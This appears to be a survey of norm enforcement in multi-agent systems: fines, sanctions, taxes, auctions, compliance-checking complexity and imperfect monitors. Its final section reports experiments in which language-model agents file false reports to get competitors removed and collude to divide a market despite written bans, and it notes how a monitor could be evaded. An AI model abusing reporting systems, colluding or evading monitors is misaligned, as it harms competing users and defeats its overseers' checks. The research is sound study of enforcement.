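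### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the payoffs for turn-taking are amounts of money. Each agent gets 2 if both comply, an agent that defects alone gets 3, and the payoff is 0 otherwise. A monitor catches each defector with probability p and fines it F, so defecting costs pF on average.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − pF |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3 − pF, 0 | −pF, −pF |

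If agent 2 complies, agent 1 prefers to comply when 2 > 3 − pF, or pF > 1. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 prefers to comply when 0 > −pF, which is true for any positive fine. So when pF > 1, compliance is *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. The fine must be above 2 if the monitor catches half of all defectors, and above 10 if it catches a tenth.

If the fine is smaller, with pF between 0 and 1, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but the two outcomes in which only one agent complies still are. The defector then treats the fine as a price for keeping the resource.

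The probability p refers to a whole run, in which an agent may break the rule many times. If each of 20 breaches has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the monitor catches the agent at least once with a probability of 64 per cent, and a fine of 2 is enough. But if the agent pays only once per run, it has no reason to stop after it has paid. Grossi and colleagues make a similar point about very severe sanctions, which leave nothing to deter an agent after its first violation. If the monitor mistakenly fines obedient agents with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1.

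A bonus of more than 1 for every agent that complies would have the same effect as the fine. The designer would have to pay the bonus to both agents in every run, whereas no agent pays the fine if it deters violations, although monitoring still costs something.

None of this follows from ranked goals alone. The threshold of 1 is the difference between levels 7 and 6 in an agent's hierarchy, and adding goals between them would raise it even if the agent ranked the outcomes the same way. A ranking shows that an agent prefers keeping the resource to taking turns, but not how much risk of a fine it would accept for the chance to keep it. To determine that, the designer needs payoffs that measure how much the agent values each outcome, on the same scale as the fine.

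CTL goals cannot express probabilities either. Suppose the system punishes agent 1 by taking the resource away when it catches the agent keeping it. If agent 2 complies, an agent 1 that defects wants goal 7, which is to be certain of reaching a point from which it *may* keep the resource forever. Even if the monitor catches 99 per cent of breaches, goal 7 stays true as long as there is some path on which the monitor misses every breach. By contrast, any chance of losing the resource makes a goal such as "certain to have the resource always" false. A designer who knows only the agents' rankings can still deter them, but only with a sanction that is certain to leave a violator on a lower level than obedience would.

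### Norms that carry sanctions

Bulling and Dastani analyse sanctions of this kind in *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016). In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer looks for rules that lead self-interested agents to produce the outcome the designer wants. Here the rules come in pairs, with one defining a violation, such as "a parked car without payment counts as a parking violation", and the other attaching a sanction, such as "a parking violation leads to a fine of 50 euros". The system applies both rules in every state and changes the facts that are true there.

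A sanction works if it changes facts that the agents' goals depend on. Suppose a driver's first choice is to park and never be fined, and the second is not to park and never be fined. Without the sanction, the driver can park without paying and get the first choice. With it, parking without paying leads to a fine and rules out both choices, so the driver pays. The ranking is enough to predict this because the fine is certain and the agents do not randomise.

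The designer's objective may depend on the agents' preferences. Bulling and Dastani therefore describe the objective as a function that assigns a formula to each possible profile of preferences. The same set of norms has to make every equilibrium satisfy the formula assigned to the agents' actual profile, whichever profile that is.

In the example of two agents who each show heads or tails, showing different sides is the violation, and the sanction makes one fact false in the resulting state. In the model, this altered state is no longer the outcome that the agents' actions specify, so the two mismatched combinations of actions become unavailable and the sanction amounts to regimentation. If both agents want to show different sides, each gets 1 without the norm and 0 with it, so the norm is not individually rational, even though the designer gets the desired behaviour.

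Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that a norm that can change any fact can steer agents in almost any direction. They suggest restricting norms to certain facts, which would be more realistic. A city can issue a fine, for example, but it cannot make it false that a driver has reached home. Their definition also counts a set of norms as successful if it leaves no equilibrium at all, because "every equilibrium" then trivially satisfies the objective, even though the norms make behaviour unpredictable.

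Checking such norms is harder than checking a Nash implementation in the compliance game. There, the designer examines one combination of choices and one deviation per agent. Here, an agent with two actions in each of 40 states has more than a trillion strategies, and the designer has to consider all their combinations:

- **Checking a set of norms** means verifying that for every profile and every combination of strategies, either the history is as desired or there is an agent with a better strategy. A question of the form "for every x, is there a y …?" belongs to Π2p, the mirror image of Σ2p, and this problem is Π2p-complete.
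- **Finding a set of norms** puts another "is there …?" in front of that question. The problem is Σ3p-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Creating good equilibria and removing bad ones

In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) uses restrictions, which may change from step to step, instead of sanctions. Each agent has a single goal, written in Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which describes one history at a time. Some games of this kind have no equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents each show heads or tails once, and agent 1 wins if the sides match while agent 2 wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have shown the other side. If a norm forbids agent 1 from showing tails, agent 2 shows tails and the game has an equilibrium. Agent 1 loses but has no other move, so the norm creates stability without bringing the loser any closer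 to its goal.

Perelli's example is a file-sharing network with two users. Each can upload a piece of its file at any step, and the other user receives it one step later. Both users want to receive data repeatedly, while the designer wants to prevent simultaneous downloads, which would overload the system. In one equilibrium the users alternate uploads, but in another they both upload at every step. A norm that bans user 1 from uploading at odd steps and user 2 from uploading at even steps removes every equilibrium with an overload.

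It does not remove the equilibrium in which nobody uploads, because neither user can obtain data by changing only its own behaviour. This outcome meets the designer's stated objective, since the system never overloads. A designer who also wants files to be shared has to include that in the objective, and the norm then has to oblige the users to upload when their turn comes.

If the designer can switch off any action at any time, a norm can again dictate an entire history, which is trivially an equilibrium because each agent has only one strategy left. Deciding whether some history meets the objective is PSPACE-complete. Perelli adds costs to make the problem more realistic, in two versions:

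- **One-off costs.** The designer pays once to equip an action with a switch and can then use the switch freely. The task is to find the cheapest set of switches that is enough. An algorithm can go through the sets in order of cost and stop at the first that works.
- **Running costs.** Every ban uses energy for as long as it lasts. A generator supplies c units per step to a store with a capacity of c_max. If the store holds l units and the current bans use b, it holds min(c_max, l + c − b) at the next step. The norm must never empty the store.

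An objective can be impossible to achieve if running the norm takes more resources than are available. If banning one upload for one step uses two units and the generator supplies one unit per step, the norm can ban an upload in only half of the steps on average. In the other steps, both users can upload at once.

The complexity class is the same with either kind of cost as when the designer is given a fixed set of switches. Creating a good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete in all three cases. Perelli gives a triply exponential method (3EXPTIME) for removing every bad equilibrium, but no matching lower bound.

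### Taxes and goals that money cannot outweigh

A tax makes an action more expensive without forbidding it. Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, study taxes on agents that care about one LTL goal first and about costs second. Let Cᵢ(ρ) be agent i's average cost per step over an infinite history ρ, and let cᵢ\* be the highest cost that a single step can have. The agent's utility is

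uᵢ(ρ) = 1 + cᵢ\* − Cᵢ(ρ) if ρ satisfies its goal, and −Cᵢ(ρ) otherwise.

Because the average cost cannot exceed cᵢ\*, every history that meets the goal is worth at least 1, and every other history is worth at most 0. A tax raises cᵢ\* along with the costs, so no tax can make an agent give up its goal. In one example, the designer wants two robots on a grid to pick apples and carry them to a basket, but the robots' only goal is never to crash into each other. Without taxes, standing still is as good for them as working. Taxes can give them a reason to work but cannot make them accept a collision.

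A *static* tax always charges the same amount for a given combination of actions in a given state. A *dynamic* tax may also depend on what has happened before, which a finite machine tracks. Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes can achieve objectives that static ones cannot.

For example, a cleaning robot should alternate between two rooms, but its only goal is to keep its costs low. The state records which room it cleaned last. A static tax on cleaning the same room twice in a row makes alternating less costly than repeating. But a robot that repeats a room once and then alternates forever has the same long-run average cost as one that always alternates, so it has no reason to avoid an occasional lapse. A dynamic tax can charge the robot at every step after its first lapse, so that only perfect alternation avoids the tax.

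Deciding whether some tax leaves at least one good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, and static taxes are enough. The designer can tax actions so that they all cost the same, which makes costs irrelevant to the agents' choices. Any equilibrium under any tax is also an equilibrium of the game without costs, so a suitable tax exists exactly when that game has a good equilibrium. Unlike Perelli's norms, taxes therefore cannot create an equilibrium where the agents' goals alone allow none.

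Ensuring that *only* good equilibria remain is harder. To remove a bad one, a tax must make some agent prefer a different strategy, and that agent must not lose its goal by switching. The preferences that the tax creates must also not lead a single agent from one strategy to another and back again. Hyland and colleagues prove that a dynamic tax can remove a finite set of bad strategy combinations if and only if both conditions can be met. When agents can use strategies with any amount of memory, the set may be infinite, and the complexity of the problem is an open question.

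The resource example shows why taxes have limited effect when agents put their goals first. Suppose each agent's goal is to have the resource again and again, and the designer taxes keeping it. Turn-taking is now an equilibrium, because both agents meet their goals and pay nothing. But there is a second equilibrium, in which agent 1 starts with the resource and keeps it because agent 2's strategy is never to return it. Agent 1 will pay any tax to keep the resource, since it cannot meet its goal otherwise, and agent 2 cannot improve its position because it never gets the resource. No tax can remove this equilibrium, but regimentation can help. If agent 2 has no choice but to return the resource, agent 1 can safely hand it over, and the tax gives it a reason to do so.

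### Buying restrictions at an auction

A designer who wants to compensate agents for restrictions must know what the restrictions cost them, and agents have a reason to exaggerate these costs. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) solve this problem with an auction in which the designer buys restrictions from the agents. Each ban costs agent i the same amount. Only agent i knows this amount, but everyone knows the probability distribution from which it is drawn. The designer attaches a value to each of several ATL formulas and wants to maximise profit, the total value of the formulas the law makes true minus the payments.

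The auction has four steps:

1. Each agent i reports a cost per ban, xᵢ.
2. The designer converts each report into a higher *virtual cost*, λᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ)/fᵢ(xᵢ), where fᵢ is the probability density of the agent's cost and Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that the cost is at most xᵢ. The added term represents what the designer has to pay beyond the real cost to get honest reports.
3. The designer chooses the law with the highest value after subtracting the virtual cost of every ban.
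4. For each ban, the agent receives the highest cost it could have reported without losing that ban.

An agent that reports a higher cost may sell fewer bans to the designer, but it does not get a higher price for the bans it still sells. Honest reporting is therefore each agent's best strategy, whatever the others report. Wu and colleagues assume that virtual costs never fall as real costs rise, and prove that no other auction with honest reports and voluntary participation gives the designer a higher expected profit.

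In their example, two agents write data to a shared storage. Only one has control at a time, but the other can still write, and an error occurs if both write at once. The cost of a ban is 10 for agent 1 and 15 for agent 2. The table shows three of the eight laws they compare. The last column assumes that all costs between 0 and 20 are equally likely, which makes the virtual cost twice the reported one.

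| Law | Bans on agent 1 | Bans on agent 2 | Value | Value minus real costs | Value minus virtual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other has control | 1 | 1 | 90 | 65 | 40 |
| Agent 1 may never apply for control, or write while agent 2 has it | 3 | 0 | 86 | 56 | 26 |

If the designer chooses among the eight laws, the mutual ban on writing wins. It would still win if agent 1 reported any cost below 14, since 90 − 30 − 2 × 14 = 32, which is what the designer gets from no law. Agent 1 therefore receives 14, and by the same reasoning agent 2 receives 19. The designer's profit is 90 − 33 = 57, compared with 65 if the agents' costs were public and the designer paid only those costs.

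Agent 1 would not gain by lying. If it reported 13, it would still receive 14, and if it reported 15, it would sell nothing. If it reported 5, the designer would choose the law with three bans on agent 1. The mechanism would pay 14 for one ban and 6.5 for each of the other two, because the designer buys three bans only if the report is below 6.5, so agent 1 would receive 27 for restrictions that cost it 30.

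Choosing the best law is FP^NP-complete. FP^NP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could consult a perfect solver for NP problems. Wu and colleagues translate the choice into an integer linear program, the problem of finding whole numbers that maximise a sum subject to linear constraints, so that designers can use existing software. Each action has a variable that is 1 if the law bans the action and 0 if not. Other variables record whether each part of each formula is true in each state. For instance, the constraints require the variable for "ψ or χ" to be at least as large as each of the variables for ψ and χ, and no larger than their sum.

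To compute the payments, the designer has to solve only a few more programs. For any fixed number of bans on agent i, the best law does not depend on agent i's own report. If the chosen law has n bans on the agent, the designer finds the best law for each number of bans from 0 to n, then finds the reports at which the choice would switch from one law to another.

The printed constraints for "until" can let a false claim count as true. In a state that only leads back to itself, "the agent can eventually get control" may count as true because it counts as true in the next state, which is the same state. Since the program maximises value, it will include the value of this false claim. The designer can prevent this by adding a countdown variable that has to fall at every step towards the required event. Negated claims with "always" need a similar repair.

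Wu and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Bulling and Dastani, who treat preferences as public information. Bulling and Dastani's designer may have to allow for several preference profiles, but the agents don't report their preferences, so they can't misreport them. In Wu and colleagues' auction, each agent reports one number, and the payments reward honesty. This requires stronger assumptions, namely that every ban costs an agent the same and that money can compensate for any ban. An agent that ranks a goal above money, as in the model of Hyland and colleagues, would not accept payment to give up a move it needs to reach that goal.

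Wu and colleagues call their method self-enforcing, but they guarantee only that an agent does not lose by accepting its payment and obeying the ban. An agent could also take the payment and break the ban. Suppose it forfeits the payment if a monitor catches it. Agent 1 saves 10 by breaking its ban and risks losing its payment of 14, so it obeys only if the chance of being caught is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Agent 2 saves 15 and risks losing 19, so the chance must be above 15/19, or about 79 per cent.

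## Deciding and checking compliance while the system runs

In the compliance game, an agent chooses once, before the system starts, whether to obey, but real agents receive new tasks and new duties while they work. A duty that was easy to meet at first may later clash with something more urgent. Whoever enforces the norms also has to keep deciding, often from incomplete observations, whether any agent has broken them.

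### Agents that weigh duties against goals

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, present N-2APL, a programming language for agents that decide during operation which norms to follow. An organisation sends each agent two kinds of message:

- *obligation(o, d, s)*: bring about o before the deadline d, or incur the sanction s;
- *prohibition(p, s)*: do not bring about p, or incur the sanction s each time you do.

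The agent adds o to its goals only to avoid s, and gives it a priority that reflects how important avoiding s is. Its other goals also have priorities and may have deadlines. As in a list of CTL goals, the priorities only put the goals in order, but here the agent does not stop at the best goal it can achieve. It prefers one higher-priority goal to any number of lower-priority ones, then pursues the lower ones if there is time.

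For each goal, the programmer supplies a plan and the time it takes. The agent can carry out only one *atomic* plan at a time. Reviewing a paper might be atomic, for example, while eating lunch and taking a train can go on alongside it. To choose its plans, the agent goes through them from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. If the plan would break a prohibition that has a higher priority than the plan, the agent drops the plan.
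2. If the plan is not atomic, the agent adopts it as long as it can finish by the deadline when started now.
3. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it among the atomic plans it has already adopted, in order of deadline. It keeps the new plan only if all of them can still finish on time.

The agent repeats this procedure whenever it considers a new plan, so an urgent goal can displace a less important plan already under way.

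The agent therefore accepts a sanction only for a goal at least as important as avoiding that sanction, either because it needs the time for that goal or because its plan to achieve it breaks a prohibition. Several small sanctions never add up to a large one, so a plan that breaks five prohibitions passes the test if its goal matters at least as much as avoiding the worst of the five sanctions.

### A reviewer with eight hours

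Alechina and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who faces a family emergency. Suppose it is 9 a.m. and the reviewer has two goals and one obligation, all with a 5 p.m. deadline. The plan for each is atomic.

| Plan | Time needed | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: deal with the emergency | 5 hours | high |
| Obligation: return a review, or go on a blacklist | 4 hours | medium |
| Goal: prepare a talk | 3 hours | low |

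Without the emergency, the reviewer would have time for both the review and the talk. But the reviewer adopts the emergency plan first, and it takes until 2 p.m. The review would then last until 6 p.m., so the reviewer drops it and accepts being blacklisted. The talk still fits and ends at exactly 5 p.m.

The agent breaks its obligation to return the review and spends three hours preparing the talk, which it considers less important. This is rational, because giving up the talk would not free enough time for the review. A "social" agent, which ranks every obligation above its own goals, would instead return the review, prepare the talk and neglect the emergency.

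If the emergency took six hours, the agent would have no time for anything else. It would still choose the emergency over the review and the talk, which take seven hours together. An agent that measured importance in numbers might decide differently. If it valued the emergency at 10, the review at 7 and the talk at 4, the review and the talk would be worth 11 together.

An N-2APL agent abandons an obligation as soon as it cannot meet the deadline, since it will incur the sanction anyway. Conference organizers who would rather have a late review than none therefore have to create a second obligation for reviewers who miss the first deadline.

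### What it costs to choose well

The selection time grows with the square of the number of plans. The resulting schedule is *preference-maximal*, meaning the agent leaves out a feasible plan only if it clashes with plans or prohibitions of equal or higher priority.

Such a schedule may not be the best when plans have equal priority. Suppose three plans have the same priority, and the first clashes with each of the other two, which are compatible. The agent may adopt only the first, although it could have carried out the other two. If no two priorities are equal, the schedule is the best under the lexicographic ranking, because dropping plans of lower priority than an omitted plan would never have made room for it.

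With numerical priorities, finding the best schedule is NP-complete. If all plans have the same deadline, this is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, with each plan's hours as its weight and its priority as its value. Alechina and colleagues therefore require only preference-maximal schedules.

They also show that small extensions can make even this weaker aim intractable. If a prohibition ends at a certain time, such as a ban on noise until 3 p.m., the agent may do best by delaying a noisy plan until then. The plan then has an earliest starting time, and scheduling tasks with both earliest starting times and deadlines is NP-complete. The same difficulty arises if a longer plan contains atomic parts, because each part must wait for the steps before it. The agent must also know in advance how long every plan takes, which is a strong assumption outside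 a controlled environment.

An N-2APL agent responds to norms without considering how other agents will behave. *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, by Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, combines goals and deadlines with a game. In its example, a student wants to keep a library book for two weeks and avoid a fine, but the library requires the book back after one week. Because these goals conflict, the student's preferences are circular until the modeller ranks avoiding the fine highest.

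In one version, the library cannot impose fines itself. The game then has two equilibria, and the student returns the book on time in only one of them. If the library obliges a finance agent to fine late borrowers, only that equilibrium remains, so the student's behaviour changes through an obligation on another agent.

### Do all, some or none of the runs comply?

A company can check its procedures against the law before anyone carries them out. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, study how much computation this takes. Their processes combine tasks in sequence, in parallel (in any order), or as alternatives of which exactly one happens. Each task makes certain facts true or false. The processes contain no loops and consist of properly nested blocks. Of the 604 processes in a reference collection from the software company SAP, 406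 meet these restrictions.

An obligation has a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. For an *achievement* obligation, the requirement must be true at least once between the trigger and the deadline, as when a restaurant customer has to pay before leaving. For a *maintenance* obligation, it must be true throughout, as when a user needs valid credentials for as long as they access secure data.

A process is *fully compliant* if every run fulfils all the obligations, *partially compliant* if at least one run does, and *not compliant* if none does. Suppose a restaurant's customers must pay before leaving, but its process lets a customer order, then pay and leave in either order, and pay by cash or card. This allows four runs. The customer pays before leaving in two of them, so the process is partially compliant. It would be fully compliant if leaving always came last, and not compliant if the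 process contained no way to pay.

Checking whether one run complies is easy. A computer goes through the run's states in order and keeps a list of the obligations in force. It reports a violation if a deadline arrives before the requirement is met, or if a condition that should be maintained fails. The time this takes is at most proportional to the number of tasks times the number of obligations times the time needed to evaluate one formula.

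The difficulty lies in the number of runs. Twenty parallel tasks can happen in more than 10¹⁸ different orders. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that

- deciding whether *some* run complies is NP-complete;
- deciding whether *all* runs comply is coNP-complete;
- deciding whether *no* run complies is coNP-complete.

In each case, a single run is enough as a proof. A run that complies shows that the answer to "some" is yes and the answer to "none" is no, while a run that does not comply shows that the answer to "all" is no. The proof is short because there are no loops, so a run never has more steps than the process has tasks.

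**Why "some" is hard.** The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a traveller on one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. The process has one task per town, all in parallel, so each run visits the towns in some order. Wherever no road leads from one town to another, an obligation forbids visiting the second immediately after the first. A run that complies is then a possible route. With towns A, B and C and roads from A to B and from B to C, there are four obligations, and of the six possible orders only A, B, C fulfils them all.

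Checking whether every run of a process complies is coNP-hard. Given any propositional formula φ, we can build a process that offers, for each variable, a choice between a task that makes the variable true and one that makes it false. A final task triggers a single obligation, which requires φ to be true. Every run complies if and only if φ is true under every choice of values, and deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete.

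### Which features cause the difficulty

The proof for "some" needs many very simple obligations, while the proof for "all" needs only one, whose requirement can be a long formula. This difference suggests where to look for easy cases.

A process is fully compliant with a set of obligations if and only if it is fully compliant with each one, so a computer can check them one at a time. Partial compliance cannot be checked this way, because each obligation may have a run that fulfils it even if no single run fulfils them all. In the example of the towns, each of the four obligations is easy to fulfil on its own.

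Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020) prove in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* that checking full compliance takes polynomial time if every trigger, requirement and deadline is a single fact or its negation. They search for a run that violates an obligation by examining individual tasks first, then combining the results for larger and larger blocks of the process.

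An even simpler case is a single obligation that is in force from start to finish and concerns one fact. Colombo Tosatto, El Kharbili and colleagues give a method in *Algorithms for Basic Compliance Problems* that checks achievement obligations in time proportional to the number of tasks. The method deletes every task that makes the required fact true. If the original process has no such task, no run complies. If it has some but deleting them leaves no complete run, every run complies. Otherwise, only some runs comply. For maintenance obligations, the time grows with the square of the number of tasks.

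In the restaurant example, deleting both ways of paying leaves no complete run, so the answer to "does the customer pay?" is "in all runs". Adding the deadline "before leaving" changes the answer to "in some".

Laws often specify what must happen after a violation. In Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen's *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, a *compensation chain* lists obligations in order, and each comes into force if the one before it is violated. If customers who leave without paying must come back and pay, all four runs in the restaurant example comply. The second obligation may fall on someone other than the violator. In an example from *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), if a body that assesses high-risk AI systems fails to meet its obligations, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

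*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, 2015) shows that allowing violations to be compensated does not move the general problem into a higher complexity class. However, it can make a tractable case intractable. One class of problems in that work is tractable partly because its processes contain no parallel tasks, but it becomes intractable if there are several obligations or if violations can be compensated.

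The table compares the main cases for structured processes without loops.

| Obligations | Do all runs comply? | Does some run comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, about a single fact | Linear or quadratic time | Linear or quadratic time |
| Several, with triggers and deadlines, each part a single fact | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Several, with triggers and deadlines, each part a formula | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
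| The same, with compensation | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

These results matter less for an ordinary company than the table suggests. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues note in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real processes are usually simple enough for a computer to check every possible run. The exceptions are settings with little computing power to spare, such as blockchains.

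### Monitors that cannot see everything

Once the system is running, a monitor has only one unfinished run to examine, and its verdict may still change. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) classifies an obligation at a given moment as active, fulfilled, violated or expired, among other states. Tracking these states takes little computation if the monitor can see everything relevant, because it only has to remember whether each norm is currently in force.

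Many monitors cannot observe everything. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) uses the example of a road with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour between positions 1 and 3. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and a camera at position 2 can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70.

A monitor is defined by the yes-or-no properties it can check in each state. It cannot distinguish two runs if these checks give the same results at every step. It can report a violation only if every run it cannot distinguish from the actual one violates the norm, and compliance only if all of those runs comply. Otherwise, it must leave the case undecided. A monitor is *perfect* for a norm if it never has to leave a case undecided.

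If better equipment is too expensive, the designer can replace the norm with one that the monitor can always decide. Alechina and colleagues call this *norm approximation*. It uses two substitutes for any condition φ that the monitor cannot check directly:

- the *inner approximation* φ⁻ is the broadest condition the monitor can check that guarantees φ;
- the *outer approximation* φ⁺ is the narrowest condition the monitor can check that is true whenever φ is.

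Let (c, O(φ), d) be the obligation to bring about φ before the deadline d once the condition c has become true, and let (c, P(φ), d) be the corresponding prohibition. The replacements are

(c, O(φ), d) → (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)

(c, P(φ), d) → (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)

Each replacement resolves the monitor's uncertainty in the agent's favour. The new obligation starts only when the monitor can establish with certainty that c is true, and any state that might fulfil the original obligation fulfils the new one. The obligation's deadline takes effect only when the monitor can establish with certainty that it has arrived. The new prohibition forbids only what the monitor can identify with certainty, and it ends as soon as the original deadline *may* have arrived.

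In the road example, c is "the car is at position 1", d is "the car is at position 3", and φ is "the car is at position 2 and going at 70 or 80". The camera can identify the positions, so only φ has to be approximated. Its inner approximation is "the car is at position 2 and going faster than 70".

| Speed at position 2 | Under the 60 limit | What the camera can conclude | Under the new norm |
|---|---|---|---|
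| 60 | complies | undecided | complies |
| 70 | violates | undecided | complies |
| 80 | violates | violates | violates |

Anyone who violates the new norm has also violated the original one, so the monitor never punishes an innocent driver. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other norm of this form that the monitor can check detects more violations while keeping that guarantee. A designer who wanted to catch every violation would have to treat every possible violation as a real one, and this camera would then fine every car at position 2.

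The drawback is that drivers at 70 go unpunished. No fine, however large, can deter them, because they have no chance of being caught. Norm-aware agents plan around the norms in force, so drivers who learn about the camera may treat 70 as the limit. A designer who has shown that the road is safe when everyone obeys the 60 limit must therefore check whether it is also safe at 70.

An agent can also meet the new norm in a way that defeats the purpose of the old one. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who sends a grade and enough empty phrases passes the check.

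If the monitor's checks are too crude, the new prohibition forbids nothing. A camera that could not measure speed at all, for example, could never establish that a violation had occurred.

Finding the best approximation can be hard. The method of Alechina and colleagues may have to go through every consistent combination of the facts involved, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. They also show that the problem is at least as hard as finding an *interpolant*, a formula that lies logically between two others and uses only the variables they share. If a common assumption in cryptography holds, some interpolants are exponentially long, so the best enforceable version of a short norm may be too long to write down.

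The alternative is to improve the monitoring. Extending what a monitor can check never increases the set of undecided runs, but each extension may cost money. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies which monitors to install on a limited budget. On a long motorway, for instance, the designer may have to choose between a few accurate cameras that enforce the true speed limit in a few places and many less accurate ones that enforce a higher limit along more of the road.

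## Experiments with language-model agents

In the formal models, a designer can read an agent's goals from a list of formulas and compute whether it has a reason to comply. A language-model agent's goals come from its training and from instructions in ordinary language rather than from such a list, so researchers have to place these agents under norms and record what they do.

### Enforcement by competitors

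Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study systems in which agents report one another's violations while competing for the same rewards. They built three simulated environments:

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents post advertisements on a social network, and each earns the votes its posts get from 64 simulated users. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, prohibit deceptive claims, among other things.
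- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and prohibit harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents harvest fish from a lake, where the stock regrows but can collapse. The norms come from a United Nations code and require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Each simulation lasts 15 rounds. All agents see the norms in their instructions, but half of the agents are "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. They made others with prompts, which ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to abuse the reporting system. The penalty for a violation is removal, after which an agent earns nothing.

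The simplest mechanism removes every agent that another agent reports. It failed because bad agents filed false reports against their competitors. With fine-tuned bad agents, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments, although Ye and Steinhardt had neither trained nor told these agents to misuse reports. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes harms all the others, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. In the other two environments, an agent gains when any competitor is removed. This fits Grossi and colleagues' point that enforcers need a reason of their own to do their duty.

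Two simple repairs only partly helped. In the first, called Checked, a small language model examines the accused agent before the mechanism removes any agent. Reporters face no penalty for false reports, and each false report uses up a check. In the second, called Backfire, the mechanism removes the reporter if the check finds no violation. This deters false reports but also removes good agents that make an honest mistake.

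The last two mechanisms estimate each agent's reliability over time. In RepVote, an agent i with vᵢ accurate and fᵢ false reports has the reliability

ρᵢ = (2 + vᵢ) / (3 + vᵢ + fᵢ)

A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and a check takes place only when this score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, while an agent whose reliability has fallen to 1/3 would have to report twice. But an agent can make up for false reports with accurate ones. EscRepVote corrects this by giving each further false report more weight:

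ρᵢ = (2 + vᵢ) / (3 + vᵢ + k(1 + 2 + … + fᵢ))

With k = 3, an agent with five accurate and five false reports has a reliability of 7/53, or 0.13. Under RepVote, its reliability would be 7/13, or 0.54. In both mechanisms, a false report only reduces the reporter's influence, so an honest mistake does not lead to removal.

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. Their score compares how quickly a mechanism removes violators with how quickly it removes compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

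| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Backfire won only against agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse the reporting system, and it did worse than chance against fine-tuned chatbot agents. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 settings, so it is the safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad agents to expect.

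The scores depend on a language model's judgement of which agents actually broke a norm. A more expensive model agreed with its judgement on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the model doing the checks.

### Written bans and enforced fines

Instructions alone may not make agents obey a norm. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. The firms often divide the market, each concentrating on one product, which weakens competition. The researchers rated this collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) in 90 runs under each of three regimes.

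| Regime | Mean rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the firms' instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Ban with warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the mean rating was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). In the third regime, an ordinary program monitors the market and can fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues justify the fines with the same kind of condition on the expected penalty as in the turn-taking example.

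The threat alone did not make most firms comply. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so much of the improvement probably came after firms had been caught. Firms also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. The program checks for the same signs of market division that determine the rating, so a firm that learned to avoid these signs and colluded in some other way would still get a good rating.

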